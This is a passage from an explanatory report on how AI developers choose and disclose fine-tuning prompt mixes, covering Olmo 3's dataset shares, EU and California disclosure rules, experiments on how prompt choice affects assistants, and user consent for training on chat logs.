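*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, is much more detailed and gives the number of examples from every component dataset. Ai2 made a Think version, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. The percentages for Olmo 3 below are calculated from these counts, using the larger model's counts where the two model sizes differ.

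| Training mix | Examples | From WildChat users | Main tasks | Set aside for other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024), supervised fine-tuning | Not given | Not given | General English 53%, reasoning and tools 21%, code 15%, exam-style questions 8% | 3% |
| Llama 3 (2024), comparisons | Not given | Not given | General English 82%, code 7%, reasoning and tools 6% | 5% |
| Olmo 3 Think (2025), supervised fine-tuning | 2,253,916 | 3% | Maths and science 42%, code 30%, precise instructions 16%, chat 4% | 4% |
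| Olmo 3 Think (2025), comparisons | 200,000 | 20% | Chat 21%, code 12%, precise instructions 11%, science 11%, maths 10% | 2% |
| Olmo 3 Think (2025), reinforcement learning | 104,869 | 7% | Maths 29%, precise instructions 29%, code 22%, chat 20% | None |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (2025), reinforcement learning | 171,950 | 11% | Maths 37%, chat 29%, precise instructions 22%, code 12% | None |

"Precise instructions" are requests with conditions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The last column undercounts requests in other languages in Olmo 3's first two stages, because WildChat's users wrote in many languages and Ai2 did not count the non-English requests separately. For reinforcement learning, Ai2 kept only WildChat's English requests.

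### Who wrote Olmo 3's prompts

The supervised fine-tuning mix for Olmo 3 Think can be traced to its component datasets:

| Origin of the prompts | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Collections of maths, science and coding problems | 1,626,165 | 72.1% |
| Requests that a model wrote from personas | 220,530 | 9.8% |
| Older prompts with checkable conditions added | 135,722 | 6.0% |
| Contributors to OpenAssistant and Aya | 103,803 | 4.6% |
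| Safety prompts, tables and questions about Olmo itself | 91,487 | 4.1% |
| WildChat users | 76,209 | 3.4% |

Ai2 didn't commission any of these sets from paid writers. The problem collections draw on other collections, some written by people and some by models, so the counts don't show exactly how many prompts came from each. The WildChat figure is a minimum because Ai2 took the older prompts from the training mix of its earlier model, Tülu 3, which also included WildChat conversations.

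In Olmo 3's training, the share of requests from real users rises from 3% in supervised fine-tuning to 20% in the preference comparisons, then falls to 7% in reinforcement learning. For the Instruct version, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that reused Ai2's recipe, reprints counts showing that WildChat supplied about 14% of the supervised fine-tuning data. The share from real users therefore ranges from 3% to 20%, depending on the training stage and the version of the model.

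Ai2 also filtered what WildChat's users had sent, removing or thinning out plain greetings and requests for pictures, which Olmo 3 can't make. When it prepared the chat prompts for reinforcement learning, it found a great deal of role-play. In an intermediate set of 57,819 examples, a character called Natsuki appeared 1,284 times and one called Monika 1,243 times. Both names come from the 2017 video game *Doki Doki Literature Club*. Ai2 then allowed each character at most ten examples, which limited how much fans of one game could influence how Olmo 3 chats.

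Ai2 set the share of each kind of data largely by benchmark scores. For supervised fine-tuning, it added each kind to a small base mix and retrained. Nearly every kind helped on at least one test, so the final mix includes some of each. Reinforcement learning was too expensive for a full set of such trials, so Ai2 used roughly equal amounts from each field, with a little more maths and precise instructions. It reused the smaller model's mix for the larger one to save time and computing power. *Olmo 3* doesn't describe any attempt to match the mix to a population of users.

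### Why a published share can mislead

A group's weight in the average reward $J$ is its share of the prompts. Its share of a published prompt count equals that weight only if training uses every listed prompt equally often and gives each one equal influence, which is rare.

One reason is that four of the problem collections in Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning contain the same prompts up to 16 times, each time with a different response. If every prompt in those four appeared 16 times, the mix would have about 934,000 different prompts instead of 2.25 million, and WildChat's share would be 8% instead of 3%. The 3% share is the better guide to WildChat's influence, since a repeated prompt affects training each time, though the 8% share better describes the variety of requests.

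Prompt counts also don't reflect the length of responses. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, every token of every response has equal weight. If the model uses 700 tokens to shorten an email and 14,000 to write a proof, the proof has twenty times the weight of the email, though each is one prompt in the table.

Some listed prompts have no effect on training. The model answers each prompt several times, and if all the answers get the same reward, Ai2 discards them because there is no difference in reward to learn from. For the smaller model, Ai2 had already removed prompts that model solved more than 62.5% of the time.

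The number of training steps also affects the results. Ai2 first ran reinforcement learning on the larger Think model for 750 steps, then continued to 2,300 on the same prompts and released the result as Olmo 3.1. The score rose from 47.6 to 68.1 on IFBench, which tests following precise instructions, but fell from 74.2 to 69.1 on AlpacaEval 2, which tests open-ended chat. The two models have identical entries in a table of prompt shares.

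Prompt counts are even less informative with Cohere's method. Cohere trained six specialist versions of Command A, for code, safety, maths, multilingual work, answering from retrieved documents, and general work with long texts. It then merged their parameters into one model. Cohere could rebalance the specialists' influence during merging without further training. For example, doubling the code specialist's weight would change the assistant without changing any prompt counts.

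Category names also make it hard to compare developers. "General English" in Llama 3 describes both a language and a kind of task. A third of the "general chat" prompts in Olmo 3 Think's reinforcement learning are college-level exam questions with set answers, which Meta would presumably have counted as exam-style. Meta could count a request to shorten an email to 80 words as general English, while Ai2 could count it as either chat or precise instructions.

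### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the summary must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning.

In the template's section on user data, providers answer yes or no to whether they trained on users' interactions with the model itself, and to whether they used data from interactions with their other products. A provider that answers yes to the second question describes the products and states whether the data was text, images, audio or video. As Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, the template has no question about how much of a source the provider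 used. A company that took 1% of its prompts from customers would give the same answer as one that took 60%.

Sizes appear only in broad bands that combine all stages of training, and the top band for text starts at 10 trillion tokens. At 10,000 tokens each, the 2.25 million examples in Olmo 3 Think's supervised fine-tuning would total about 23 billion tokens, less than 0.25% of 10 trillion. A developer could therefore replace all its fine-tuning prompts and still report the same size band.

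The user-data questions also leave out logs that someone else collected, because they cover only data from the provider's own users. A company that downloads WildChat can report it as a publicly available dataset and truthfully answer no to both questions.

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover, among other things, the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points (a range is enough), whether the data include personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law doesn't require developers to report separately on customer logs or to give the share of data from each source.

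### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have filed

The European duty to publish summaries of training content began on 2 August 2025, but enforcement started only a year later, and models already on the market have until August 2027. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public list that grew out of the same project, had 80 summaries, including some from each of the six companies. It also listed 46 models that appeared to need a summary but had none.

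OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) answers no to the first question about user data and yes to the second. It says OpenAI may train on individuals' interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, subject to their settings and opt-outs. Anyone reading only the first answer could easily conclude that OpenAI doesn't train on chats. The likely reason for the first answer is that the summary dates from the day before GPT-6 Astra's release, when the model had no customers. Chats with older models in ChatGPT would then count as data from another product.

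Anthropic answered yes to both questions for Claude Opus 5, in a summary dated the day it released the model. It may have counted its employees' use of unreleased versions. The difference between its answers and OpenAI's doesn't show that Anthropic used more of its customers' conversations than OpenAI did.

OpenAI's user data included text, images, audio and video, while Anthropic lists only text. OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated synthetic data. It also says that experienced professionals created examples of real-world knowledge work, but doesn't say whether their tasks outnumbered customers' requests.

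Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists "user data" from Google's products and services as one of several sources of training data. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores companies on disclosure, marked the specific sources of Google's usage data as "Not disclosed". Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (July 2026) then gave one example, users' chats with Gemini Apps. The summary covers at least eight models, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, so readers can't tell from it whether the mix of training data differed between them.

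The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades the summaries for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. GPT-6 Astra's summary received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5's a C and a D+, and Gemini 3 Pro's a C+ and a C. The lab's assessment *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives that summary's section on user data zero out of 100 for clarity and notes that Anthropic didn't list the services that supplied the data.

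In January, the summaries for SmolLM3, Apertus and Bielik all scored 100% for transparency about user data. Maynard reports that all three had answered that they used no user data, so they had little to explain. A high score for transparency about user data therefore doesn't mean that a model learned from a representative set of users. Nobody outside the companies audits any of these answers.

### Reasons for keeping the mix secret

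The main argument for secrecy is commercial. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the level of detail required by the template varies by source to protect providers' trade secrets. A tested data mix is worth protecting because a competitor who copied it would save much of the expense of testing. Even Ai2 couldn't afford to try every combination for reinforcement learning.

In early 2026 Google and OpenAI also told the news outlet Euractiv that they were still working to understand the requirements, as Blankvoort and colleagues recount. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* argued that the short passages in companies' model cards gave far less detail than the template required. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argued that well-funded laboratories should be able to file the form if smaller developers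 could. The later filings support this argument, since Google and Anthropic had both completed the form by the end of July 2026, before enforcement began.

The trade-secret argument is harder to dismiss. Ai2 publishes everything, but it is a nonprofit and doesn't depend on selling an assistant, so it doesn't show that OpenAI could do the same without hurting its business. Still, trade secrecy is a much stronger reason to withhold detailed recipes than to withhold the rough share of prompts that came from each source. A competitor would gain little from learning that customers supplied between 10% and 30% of the fine-tuning prompts, and the template already uses similar ranges for the size of the training data.

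## Does changing the prompts change the model?

Companies keep their mix of fine-tuning prompts secret, which would hardly matter if assistants turned out much the same with any mix. Researchers can check whether they do by fine-tuning copies of one model on different prompts and giving every copy the same test. But it is hard to change only the prompts. Supervised fine-tuning needs a response to each prompt, so new prompts usually come with new responses, often from a different writer.

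### Two sets of prompts, one writer of responses

*Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025) compares real users' prompts with a model's prompts while keeping the writer of the responses the same. The real prompts were opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Removing duplicates and conversations flagged as toxic left 453,889 prompts. Llama 3.1 405B and Gemma 2 27B wrote new responses to replace the originals. The other prompts came from Magpie, which gets a tuned model to write the user's turn. Two of the Magpie datasets have responses from the same two models.

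Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, on equal numbers of examples from each source. They scored the resulting models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers GPT-4 marks from 1 to 10.

| Writer of the responses | Examples | Magpie's prompts | Users' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 5.82 | 6.50 |

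Models trained on users' prompts scored 0.6 to 0.7 points higher. When a model answered the whole test five times, its average score varied by only about 0.1, so random variation in the answers can't explain the gap.

But responses mattered much more than prompts. The same small model scored 4.15 when fine-tuned on the best of the original LMSYS-Chat-1M responses, which mostly came from weaker models of 2023, and 6.82 when fine-tuned on new responses from Llama 3.1 405B. Magpie's newer responses may therefore largely explain why it beat collections of human-written prompts in earlier comparisons.

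The selection may have favoured the users' prompts a little. To match the size of the smaller Magpie dataset, Ma and colleagues kept the examples whose responses a model scored highest, about one in nine. Magpie's creators also filter their data, but a larger pool leaves more room to choose. The test, MT-Bench, may also suit these users, since the researchers who created it later published LMSYS-Chat-1M.

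OLMo 2 13B was the exception among the four models that Ma and colleagues fine-tuned, scoring 6.85 with a Magpie dataset and 6.49 with users' prompts. This Magpie dataset included follow-up requests, while the users' set had only opening messages. After training on users' prompts, OLMo 2 did better on the first part of each question (7.50 against 7.16) but far worse on the second, a follow-up (5.39 against 6.50). Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same two datasets and handled follow-ups about equally well with either, which suggests that leaving out a kind of prompt can hurt one model and not another.

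In *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026) later tried some of these datasets on larger tests, including WildBench, which has 1,024 tasks from real users' conversations. Llama 3.1 8B scored 30.9 on WildBench when trained with the users' prompts and 26.9 with Magpie's. A newer model, Qwen3 8B, scored slightly higher with Magpie's prompts, 42.9 to 42.1, although it still did better on MT-Bench with the users' prompts. A third dataset, which a model had made by rewriting web text into requests and responses, led to higher WildBench scores than either.

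Different models wrote the responses in these datasets, so the results can't isolate the effect of the prompts. They are still a reason to be cautious about MT-Bench, which Ichinose and colleagues also consider too small. Responses made a big difference here too. After training on prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, Llama 3.1 8B scored from 30.9 to 54.1 on WildBench, depending on how the responses were produced.

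### Reinforcement learning with only the requests changed

Reinforcement learning allows a cleaner test, because the developer supplies only prompts. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) first taught Llama 3.1 8B to write out its reasoning before answering. They then ran reinforcement learning on three sets of prompts, with the same reward model each time.

| Prompts for reinforcement learning | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Creative writing | Exam questions (MMLU-Redux) |
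|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational requests from WildChat | 38.1 | 52.3 | 80.9 | 61.7 |
| UltraFeedback, a common set for preference training | 35.5 | 47.3 | 78.0 | 50.7 |
| Random sample of the Tülu 3 training mix | 22.2 | 42.7 | 76.4 | 59.5 |

WildBench scores range from −100 to 100, and the others from 0 to 100. Bhaskar and colleagues think the UltraFeedback prompts were too simple. The Tülu 3 sample contained a lot of mathematics and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules), so it gave less practice in ordinary conversation.

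WildBench takes its tasks from WildChat, so it probably favours the first row. But the prompt sets rank in the same order on AlpacaEval 2 and creative writing, whose tasks come from other sources. They rank differently on the exams, where UltraFeedback scores well below the random sample.

The reward model had an even larger effect than the prompts. When Bhaskar and colleagues kept the WildChat prompts but switched to a weaker reward model, the WildBench score fell from 38.1 to −5.9. By this measure, a developer with excellent prompts and a poor reward model would end up with a worse assistant than one with poor prompts and an excellent reward model.

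### Taking out one kind of prompt

Developers often test a training mix by removing one part and retraining, which they call an ablation. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports several for Ai2's earlier assistant. Each row below describes a separate model, made by supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B. The persona data are model-written requests involving mathematics, code and precise instructions.

| Data removed | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Precise instructions (IFEval) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Safety | Average of all tests |
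|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 72.8 | 76.2 | 93.1 | 60.1 |
| WildChat | 7.5 | 70.1 | 75.8 | 95.2 | 58.9 |
| Persona data | 13.5 | 53.6 | 76.8 | 93.9 | 58.6 |
| Mathematics | 12.0 | 70.6 | 64.1 | 93.5 | 58.2 |
| Safety | 12.4 | 71.0 | 76.9 | 74.7 | 58.0 |

In each row, most of the drop is in one column. Without the requests from WildChat's users, the assistant's score for open-ended chat fell by two-fifths, while its mathematics score barely fell and its safety score rose slightly. Ai2 also trained the full mix with five different random seeds, and the average score stayed between 59.8 and 60.1, so the drops in the last column are larger than chance would produce. There are no such figures for individual tests.

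An ablation that drops a dataset removes its responses along with its prompts and leaves a smaller training set. The results therefore show what the whole dataset contributes, but not how much of that comes from the prompts.

*Olmo 3* reports Ai2's trials of adding each kind of data to a base mix. WildChat raised the AlpacaEval score from 5.8 to 19.2, while none of the seven other additions raised it above 6.8. This result agrees well with the ablation.

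Some other effects were harder to predict. Adding precise instructions raised the school mathematics score from 30.1 to 42.2, while adding mathematics raised it only to 39.7. The precise instructions also cut a programming score from 23.2 to 14.6. Perhaps the model had been losing marks in mathematics for failing to present its answers as the test required, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

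Adding prompts for a skill improved that skill much less reliably when Ai2 trained on comparisons between responses. Increasing the share of coding prompts made Olmo 3 worse on coding tests. Earlier, adding comparisons on persona-based mathematics or coding requests to Tülu 3's training had improved neither skill. *Olmo 3* attributes its result to the contrast between the two responses in each pair. If both responses to a coding prompt are good programs, a model learns little from seeing which one was preferred, however many coding prompts the developer adds.

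For Tülu 3, Ai2 paired up the responses to about 64,000 prompts in more ways, which produced 383,000 comparisons but hardly changed the average score. Adding comparisons on new prompts did raise scores, so a developer can't make up for a narrow set of requests by collecting more comparisons of responses to the same ones.

Ai2 decided early on to take at most 35% of the prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct's comparisons from WildChat, explaining in a footnote, "If you read Wildchat prompts for a month, you would too." So its experiments covered only part of the possible range.

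### Training on the prompts of a public ranking

Chatbot Arena ranks assistants by its visitors' votes, so developers have a reason to train on the kinds of prompts those visitors write. The companies whose models appear there also receive some of the prompts. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had 62.8% of this data.

The same paper tests how much such data helps. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps, each with a different share of data from Chatbot Arena. The rest of the data came from Cohere's collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. They used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B assistant on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice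 exam covering many academic subjects.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the exam score fell slightly. The first 30 percentage points of Arena data raised the win rate by 19 points, and the next 40 raised it by only 7. This fits the idea that having some prompts of a given kind matters more than their exact share, though three training runs are too few to establish how the win rate varies with that share.

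*The Leaderboard Illusion* concludes that the gains are highly specific to the Arena. MMLU is weak evidence for that, because a multiple-choice exam has little to do with how well an assistant handles anyone's requests. A better check would have used requests from a different group of users, such as office workers who want emails shortened. The responses in the two pools may also have differed in quality.

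However, there is good reason to expect that training on Arena prompts helps somewhat more on the Arena than elsewhere. Of the prompts that reached the Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, so a developer with December's log already had some of January's test prompts. Visitors also favor certain topics. A released sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. A developer can benefit without training on any of these requests directly, for example by using their mix to decide how much weight to give other data.

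### Languages and dialects

Speakers of the same language can also gain unequally from fine-tuning. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) tested nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families at different stages of training. Each model had to guess a secret word from the transcript of a game in which one player gave hints and another tried to guess the word. The players were American, Indian or Nigerian speakers of English.

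Before fine-tuning, accuracy was about equally low on American, Nigerian and Indian transcripts, at roughly 5% for Llama 2 and 8% for Mistral. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy for all three groups, but most for Americans. In one version of Mistral, it rose by 29.3 percentage points on American transcripts, 20.3 on Nigerian ones and 15.2 on Indian ones. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1.

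Ryan and colleagues couldn't show that a shortage of Indian and Nigerian requests was the cause. They tested models that others had released, which differed in many ways, and they didn't count the dialects in the training prompts. The models may have learned more about American life in pretraining, and fine-tuning may only have made that knowledge usable.

The evidence on whole languages is somewhat stronger because Ryan and colleagues could count the languages in the data. Tülu 2 was meant for English, but 13.1% of its supervised fine-tuning data was non-English, mostly because of ShareGPT's users. After fine-tuning, the model improved at reading comprehension in all nine languages they tested and at finding answers in a passage in six of them. Zephyr, whose fine-tuning data was 99.9% English, got significantly worse at finding answers in a passage in six of the nine.

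A large training set may contain very little in some speakers' languages. Tülu 2's training set had 71 Bengali examples out of roughly 1.3 million, and the model's score for finding answers in Bengali passages fell by 8.2%. Zephyr's training set had none, and its score fell by 9.7%. The two assistants started from different base models, so the small difference between these drops is weak evidence that the 71 examples helped.

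Ryan and colleagues also found a case in which a reward model's preferences didn't carry over to the assistant. They had the reward model for Starling, another assistant, score answers to questions such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking of countries had a correlation of 0.93 with Americans' ranking in a 2017 poll. Starling's ranking barely resembled the reward model's and stayed close to that of the underlying Mistral model. The researchers infer that such questions were so rare among the training prompts that the reward model couldn't influence how Starling answered them. But rewards can sometimes affect answers to prompts unlike those used in training, as with the goblins in ChatGPT.

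### Habits that carry over to new requests

Some of what an assistant learns depends little on the particular prompts. In the best-known example, researchers at Meta and several universities 
built LIMA in 2023 by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen responses. Human judges found its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. The researchers argued that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and needs only a few examples to learn how to talk to users.

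However, those 1,000 prompts were deliberately varied. Most came from question-and-answer sites, how-to articles and a creative writing forum, and the researchers wrote others themselves. LIMA is therefore good evidence that a prompt set can be small, but weaker evidence about whether it can be narrow.

Bhaskar and colleagues got a similar result using reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B, straight from pretraining, on about 7,000 prompts from WildChat's users. Their model averaged 15.6 on three chat tests, compared with 10.1 for Meta's own assistant, which was trained on more than 25 million examples. But Meta's assistant did much better on exam questions, by 70.0 to 56.2, and on following precise instructions, so Meta's larger training effort had improved abilities that the chat tests didn't measure.

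Training on a narrow set of prompts can produce part of the improvement that chat prompts produce. Qwen 2.5 7B scored about −66 on WildBench before any fine-tuning. A version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics scored 4.9, although the training included no requests for essays or emails. The version that Bhaskar and colleagues trained on chat prompts, also without supervised fine-tuning, scored 22.2. Mathematics alone therefore seems to have produced most of the improvement, probably because it taught the model to respond to a request and then stop. The gap between the two trained versions is still large, but they came from separate projects that differed in other ways.

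Narrow training can also damage skills outside its range. When Ai2 ran reinforcement learning only on precise instructions, Olmo 3 got better at following them and worse at open-ended chat. Training on a mix of prompts avoided this trade-off, but it also added a model that scored the quality of chat responses, so the change in prompts may not fully explain the result.

Instruction-following also carries over between languages, as it sometimes did with InstructGPT. Ma and colleagues studied this in more detail with Japanese. They machine-translated their users' prompts, had the same two models answer in Japanese, and fine-tuned five models on the responses. When trained on Gemma's responses, four of the five scored higher on a Japanese version of MT-Bench than the assistants that the models' own developers had released.

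Swallow is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had extra pretraining on Japanese text. After fine-tuning in English, it followed Japanese instructions about as well as the ordinary Llama did after fine-tuning in Japanese. Fine-tuning was enough for writing, role-play and science, but the models needed the extra pretraining for the humanities, which included Japanese history and social manners.

This division of labour is sensible, but the Japanese prompts were translations of what the Arena's English-speaking users had asked. Probably few of those users wanted help with a condolence letter in formal Japanese or a form from a Tokyo ward office. The experiment shows that fine-tuning on translated requests doesn't supply cultural knowledge, but not how much requests from people in Japan, with good answers, would have helped.

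### Quality for whom?

The prompt mix most clearly affects skills that need specific practice, such as obeying a word limit, solving mathematics problems or refusing a dangerous request. Open-ended chat also gets worse when the training data lacks real users' requests. The basic habit of answering a request can be learned from few examples and carries over to new subjects and languages. Knowledge of a culture seems to come mainly from pretraining. The effect of the prompts is harder to predict when a model is trained on comparisons between responses, because the difference between the responses can matter more than the subject of the prompt.

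Nearly all of these experiments measure quality, usually with another language model as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 averages over its own 805 prompts, so an assistant that improves at advertising copy and gets worse at emails to suppliers may get the same score as before. When Ai2 removed WildChat, the score fell from 12.4 to 7.5, which shows that a judge rated the answers lower but not which users would have noticed.

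Only the dialect test reports separate results for different kinds of speakers. If Ryan and colleagues had reported only the equally weighted average of the three groups for that version of Mistral, a gain of 21.6 points, readers would not have known that American speakers gained almost twice as much as Indian speakers.

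## Did users agree to have their logs reused?

Users agreed to the reuse of their logs in very different ways. Some accepted a clear exchange for their data before they typed anything, while others did not change a setting they may never have seen.

### From a clear exchange to a shared link

Agreement is stronger when users learn about the training before they type, must actively accept it, and can refuse without losing the service.

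WildChat did well on the first two counts, since visitors had to agree to publication before they could use its free chatbot. An office worker who pasted an email there could easily have known that strangers might read it. However, anyone who refused did not get free access.

Ouyang and colleagues report that customers saw an alert whenever they used an InstructGPT model in the Playground, warning that OpenAI might train on their data. The alert had no option to accept or decline, so customers could refuse only by no longer using the model there.

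OpenAI lets organisations that use its API opt in to sharing their inputs and outputs. The setting is off by default, and organisations that turn it on can stop sharing at any time. They lose nothing by refusing, which arguably makes this a freer agreement than WildChat's. It is also easier to forget, since someone who turned the setting on in January may not think of it when pasting a contract in November.

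With an opt-out default, the developer trains on a user's logs unless the user turns the setting off. Most people never change a default, as King, Klyman and colleagues point out in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025). Suppose one user in ten changes the setting, whatever the default is. The developer then gets the logs of 10% of users under an opt-in default and 90% under an opt-out default, even though users' wishes are the same in both cases.

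The evidence of consent is weakest for ShareGPT, a browser extension that turned a ChatGPT conversation into a public link. Other developers later downloaded tens of thousands of these conversations to train their own models. Users had agreed to make a conversation public, perhaps to show it to a friend, but the developers never asked them for permission to train on it. People who share a link don't necessarily expect every later use of it. OpenAI once let search engines index shared chats, but King and colleagues note that it removed the feature after a public backlash.

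### Six companies' policies in 2025

King and colleagues, at Stanford, studied the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started from each company's main policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened an account with each chatbot to look for more documents. They found 28, six from OpenAI. They classified the contents by hand. Most of their categories came from California's consumer privacy law and some from European law, and they added new ones for practices specific to chatbots. A second member of the team reviewed each person's work.

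The researchers conclude that all six companies train on consumers' chats by default, counting a change that Anthropic announced after May. The evidence is weakest for Amazon. Its privacy policies didn't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that the company might use interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". They found no clear way to opt out at Meta.

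Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Google kept chats for 18 months by default, but for three years if human reviewers had read them. This matters for consent because a company can train on a chat long after the user has forgotten it.

The companies also treated minors differently. Anthropic accepted only adults but didn't verify ages at sign-up. Microsoft accepted teenagers but said it didn't train on the chats of signed-in users under 18, and Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI described no separate rule, so King and colleagues infer that they probably trained on teenagers' chats by default. This is doubtful for Amazon, which allowed users aged 13 and over according to the paper's text but not according to its summary table.

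Only Microsoft described removing names, contact details and sensitive personal data from chats before training. A chat can reveal more about someone than a form does. A form might record that a person has HIV, but someone asking a chatbot for help may also explain how they caught it.

Privacy policies are better evidence of what companies allow themselves to do than of what they do. In many of the passages, the company says only that it "may" train on something. King and colleagues assume that a company does so unless it explicitly denies it, which is a sensible precaution for a user. But a policy can't establish whether a particular chat, or kind of chat, ever reached a training set.

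### What an opt-out leaves in place

Sharing is still on by default for ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro accounts, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. The setting is called "Improve the model for everyone", a name that King and colleagues criticise for making users feel guilty about refusing. Anthropic asks Claude users for their preference when they sign up. Google (2026) directs Gemini users to their activity settings to control whether it uses their data to improve its AI.

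Turning these settings off doesn't end every use of a chat:

| Product | What the company may still use |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Conversations in which the user rates a response; sessions in Trusted Access programs, which support sensitive work such as cybersecurity; Codex environments, which have a separate setting |
| Claude | Conversations in which the user rates a response; conversations flagged for safety review, which can train Anthropic's safety models |
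| Gemini | Chats needed to respond to the user or to protect Google and the public, sometimes with human reviewers; anonymised data made from chats |

The exception for ratings is easy to trigger by accident. Suppose the office worker has opted out, gets a shortened email without the delivery date, and clicks the thumbs-down button to complain about that one answer. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may then train on the entire conversation, including the pasted message. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* has a similar rule, though Anthropic first separates the conversation from the user's ID.

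OpenAI and Anthropic also treat old chats differently when a user opts out. OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations after the user opts out. Anthropic also promises, in *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, to leave previously stored chats out of future training runs, but it doesn't remove them from models it has already trained or from runs that have already started. Users of either product can also keep a single conversation out of ordinary training by opening a temporary chat in ChatGPT or an incognito chat in Claude.

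### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Anthropic was the last of the six companies to train on chats by default. Under its *Privacy Policy* (2025), which took effect that February, it promised not to train on users' chats unless they opted in, reported a response, or wrote something its systems flagged for safety review. On 28 August, it announced new terms that made training the default.

The new terms in Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) cover the Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code when people use it through those accounts. They don't cover Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education or the API, even when a customer reaches the API through Amazon or Google. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise, and it keeps feedback for five years. If a user deletes a conversation, Anthropic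 won't use it in future training.

The terms apply only to new or resumed chats. Anthropic's current rules allow it to use the entire conversation when someone resumes an old chat, so a user who added a line in October to a chat from June may have made the June messages available as well.

Existing users saw a pop-up window. Its title, "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies", didn't mention training (MacRumors, *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats*, 2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* (2025) describes a large black "Accept" button, a faint "Not now" button, and a small training switch that was already on. "Not now" only postponed the decision. To keep using Claude, users had to choose by 28 September, a deadline Anthropic later moved to 8 October.

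Anthropic described the change as "giving users the choice" to help improve Claude. The Decoder called the window a dark pattern, a design that steers people towards a decision they might not otherwise make. In *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, Wheeler (2025) also described the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out.

Users had a choice under both the old terms, which let them opt in to contributing chats, and the new ones. The new terms changed what happened to people who didn't think about the choice. Someone who pressed the most prominent button without reading agreed to training and to five years' storage. The window gave users more notice than a switch buried in a settings menu, but two equally large buttons, "Allow training" and "Don't allow training", would fit Anthropic's description much better.

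### GitHub Copilot's change of April 2026

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects, made a similar change to its programming assistant, Copilot. On 25 March 2026, it announced that from 24 April it would train on data from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opted out. GitHub kept users opted out if they had already turned off an earlier setting that let it collect this data for product improvement.

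In addition to typed requests, GitHub may use code near the cursor, comments, file names, the structure of a project, and the suggestions a programmer accepts or edits. It may share all of this with Microsoft, but not with outside AI companies.

In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub promises not to train on private code "at rest", meaning the stored files. But users could easily miss that if they open one of those files and use Copilot, GitHub may train on the snippets that Copilot processes.

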